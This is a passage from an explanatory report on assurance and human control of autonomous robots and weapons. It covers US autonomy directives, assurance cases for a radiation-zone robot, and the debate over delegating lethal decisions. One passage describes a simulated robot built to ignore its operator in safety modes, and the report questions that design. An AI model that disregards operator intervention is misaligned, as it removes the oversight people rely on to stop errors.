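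These procedures protect later missions more than the current one. If an enemy introduces a new kind of decoy, a review may eventually account for it, but the only safeguard for a weapon already in flight is the rule about ending the attack or asking an operator. That rule works only if the weapon detects that something is wrong.

The directive is much vaguer about how quickly a person must be able to intervene. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but gives no number of seconds. Reviewers could calculate one for a particular weapon from the reaction budget. If a weapon fires four seconds after alerting its operator, the takeover times used earlier (2.7 seconds on average) imply that the operator would be too late about 14% of the time. The directive does not specify whether that would be acceptable.

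It also exempts some of the fastest weapons from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects, not people. It would probably cover an air-defence battery like the Patriot in automatic mode. The testing requirements still apply, but the senior officials don't have to ask whether an operator could realistically stop a mistake in time.

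The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgment when deciding to launch the weapon. Even a US Army colonel responsible for defence against drones misread it, saying in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* rejects this reading.

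The 2023 revision kept that phrase but relaxed another. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, notes that the earlier text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the new one requires only "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an opponent who adapts. Officials must decide how much confidence is sufficient.

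The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed but non-binding advice. Its methods include runtime assurance, assurance cases, tests against an adversary, and further testing after the forces have accepted a system. It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, and that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. If so, a commander who sends a robot outside its envelope takes back that responsibility, because the designers can no longer ensure its safety.

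US policy is changing quickly. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive on autonomy in weapons to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline for the update fell in early September. In July, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved separate rules, though panel approval alone does not make them law.

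At the same time, the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) wants faster approvals. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Under it, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and may grant time-limited approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids pointless work, but it makes it more important that somebody looks for such changes, including new enemy tactics that leave the weapon and its configuration unchanged.

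The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including systems that never carry a weapon. For nuclear sites, regulators from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published principles for the use of AI. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) summarises these principles. The regulators want more assurance where a system is more autonomous or its failure would be more serious. They also want operators to be able to intervene and safety documents to be updated as the system changes. They emphasise detecting drift and tracking every configuration, which supports renewed checks after a change. The summary does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene.

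### Keeping an assurance case up to date

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pump-hall robot, the main claim might be that it can close the valve and return without failing. Smaller claims would support this one, for instance that the total dose stays under 10 gray, and calculations or tests would support each of them.

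The University of York's SACE guidance (short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) sets out how to build such a case in eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify the hazardous scenarios that could arise in it.
3. Decide how the robot can operate safely in those scenarios.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Deal with hazardous failures of the robot itself.
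7. Deal with operation outside the context.
8. Verify the robot against its requirements.

The seventh stage is unusually relevant to hostile settings. In the pump hall, it would require evidence that the robot detects a dose rate above 0.5 gray per minute and that leaving at once is a good response. Without this stage, an assurance case could be complete and correct for the expected conditions but contain no argument about the minutes after 10:17.

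Engineers also have to update the case when they learn something new. After the mission, they know that the dose rate can reach 1.2 gray per minute. If they adopt this as the new limit of the envelope, the six minutes needed to finish and leave could add 7.2 gray, so the abort limit falls from 7 gray to 2.8. At the normal rate of 0.2 gray per minute, the robot would have to leave after 14 minutes instead of 35. The claim that the robot stays out of a forbidden stairwell is unaffected. The waiting times in the lost-link rule need review because the planners chose them for a lower dose rate.

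Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that engineers still do most of this maintenance by hand, and that it is expensive and prone to error. They propose a framework with three phases. Before deployment, engineers verify the robot and build the case, marking each claim that depends on an assumption about the real world. During operation, monitors check those assumptions and a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails or a score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. In the third phase, engineers use the robot's logs to classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, then renew the evidence, starting with claims that are critical to safety or easy to recheck.

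Only the first phase has been implemented. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a program that reruns the model checker PRISM whenever an engineer saves a changed requirement, then rebuilds the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to add the markers for the later phases and link the results of a second verification tool by hand. The monitors and the automatic analysis of changes are future work, so there is no evidence yet that the framework would detect a failed assumption in time or reopen the right claims.

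The example is a simulated robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. Above one radiation threshold, it slows down. Above a second, it stops and waits for someone to recover it. It ignores its operator in both modes so that nobody can override the safety rules. The verification shows that the robot follows these rules, but the rules could be harmful. If the pump-hall robot stopped at 10:17 instead of leaving, it would reach its limit of 10 gray in five and a half minutes. People might then have to enter the radiation to recover it, which the robot was meant to prevent. Abeywickrama and colleagues also describe the second mode as an immediate withdrawal, which could be safer, but they didn't model it that way.

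Even a finished version of the framework could not replace the rules in the mission plan. When a claim is reopened, engineers learn that their argument has a gap, but the robot still needs instructions for the next ten seconds.

### What practitioners consider unresolved

The problem of change was also a main topic of the workshop that Farrell and colleagues report. The organisers ran two workshop series, one on formal verification and one on software agents and robots, and held this joint meeting in the Netherlands in June 2024 to bring the two communities together. They describe the groups they wanted but not how they chose individual participants. Everyone on the participant list worked at a university except one person from a French aerospace research centre and one from a software company.

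Their conclusions are therefore informed opinions from people who develop verification methods, and a survey of robot operators might have produced a different list of problems. The conclusions are also not independent of the framework above, because Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis took part in the workshop and co-authored the framework.

The participants agreed that using a robot in conditions its designers didn't foresee can invalidate earlier verification, and that it is hard to tell how much of that verification engineers can reuse. The requirements may change too, for example after an accident or a new law. The participants recommended designs that engineers can verify piece by piece, so that fitting a new gripper doesn't require verifying the navigation software again. Piecewise verification is harder when the surroundings change, because mud or radiation can affect every piece at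 once.

How to combine different kinds of verification is also unresolved. Engineers might prove that the software is correct, test the sensors and simulate the whole mission. Farrell and colleagues ask whether these results deserve the same confidence, whether anyone can combine them into a single figure, and whether the methods are checking the same property.

The nuclear robot is required to switch to its cautious mode whenever radiation reaches warning level. The formula that Abeywickrama and colleagues give to PRISM instead checks whether the robot is certain to be in cautious mode during warning-level radiation at least once. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the next ten would pass, while one that always met the requirement would fail if its patrol might never encounter such radiation. Their second tool does check the speed command after each reading, so the error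 may be harmless here. But an assurance case that listed both tools' results under the same description would look stronger than it is.

The workshop estimated that reusable patterns for assurance cases are 10 to 20 years away, and that self-verifying robots and broad acceptance by regulators are more than 20 years away. Until then, operators who send robots into hostile settings will have to rely on narrower operating envelopes and on people who keep the assurance case up to date.

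### The dispute over delegated authority in weapons

A bad rule for a robot in a pump hall mostly risks losing the robot, but the same kind of rule in a weapon can determine whether a person dies. People have long disputed which decisions they may settle in advance.

Supporters of advance authorisation argue that some threats move too fast for operators to approve each response. A missile that appears 6 km away and flies at 600 m/s arrives in ten seconds, and several at once overload a crew just as simultaneous alarms overload the operator of several robots. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, extends the argument to future war in general, suggesting that speed and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon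 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic systems.

The directive would permit more autonomy than the Pentagon says it uses now. An official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

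Critics object that some decisions require a person to judge the circumstances at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, and supervision by people who can intervene in time. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

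Supporters of autonomous weapons can argue that the commander judges the circumstances in advance. Someone who launches a homing missile often can't call it back either, and relies on having chosen a place and time where it will find only the intended target. If the commander limits the weapon to an empty stretch of sea for two minutes, the judgment made at launch will probably still hold when the weapon strikes. Requiring a human decision for each incoming missile could also cause delays that kill the people the weapon protects.

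Critics answer that many battlefields change faster than that. In the earlier example, a car could drive into the checked area in 33 seconds. A soldier can surrender in one second, and a time limit short enough to rule out a surrender would leave the weapon hardly any time to act. This is a strong reason to treat weapons that target people differently from those that shoot down missiles, and the directive makes a similar distinction in its exemption for defensive weapons. Outside that exemption, however, it allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them.

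Critics also have to explain what human judgment adds when the person has little time and no independent information, as with the Patriot crews. They can reply that the crew should be given better information, or should hold fire when it is missing. Holding fire is a reasonable default in an attack, since the usual result is a missed target. In defence against a missile, it may get the crew killed, so the case for authorising the weapon in advance is much stronger.

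According to NDTV, the revised doctrine warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. Until somebody does, the commander who writes the mission plan has to decide how long a judgment about a target remains valid.
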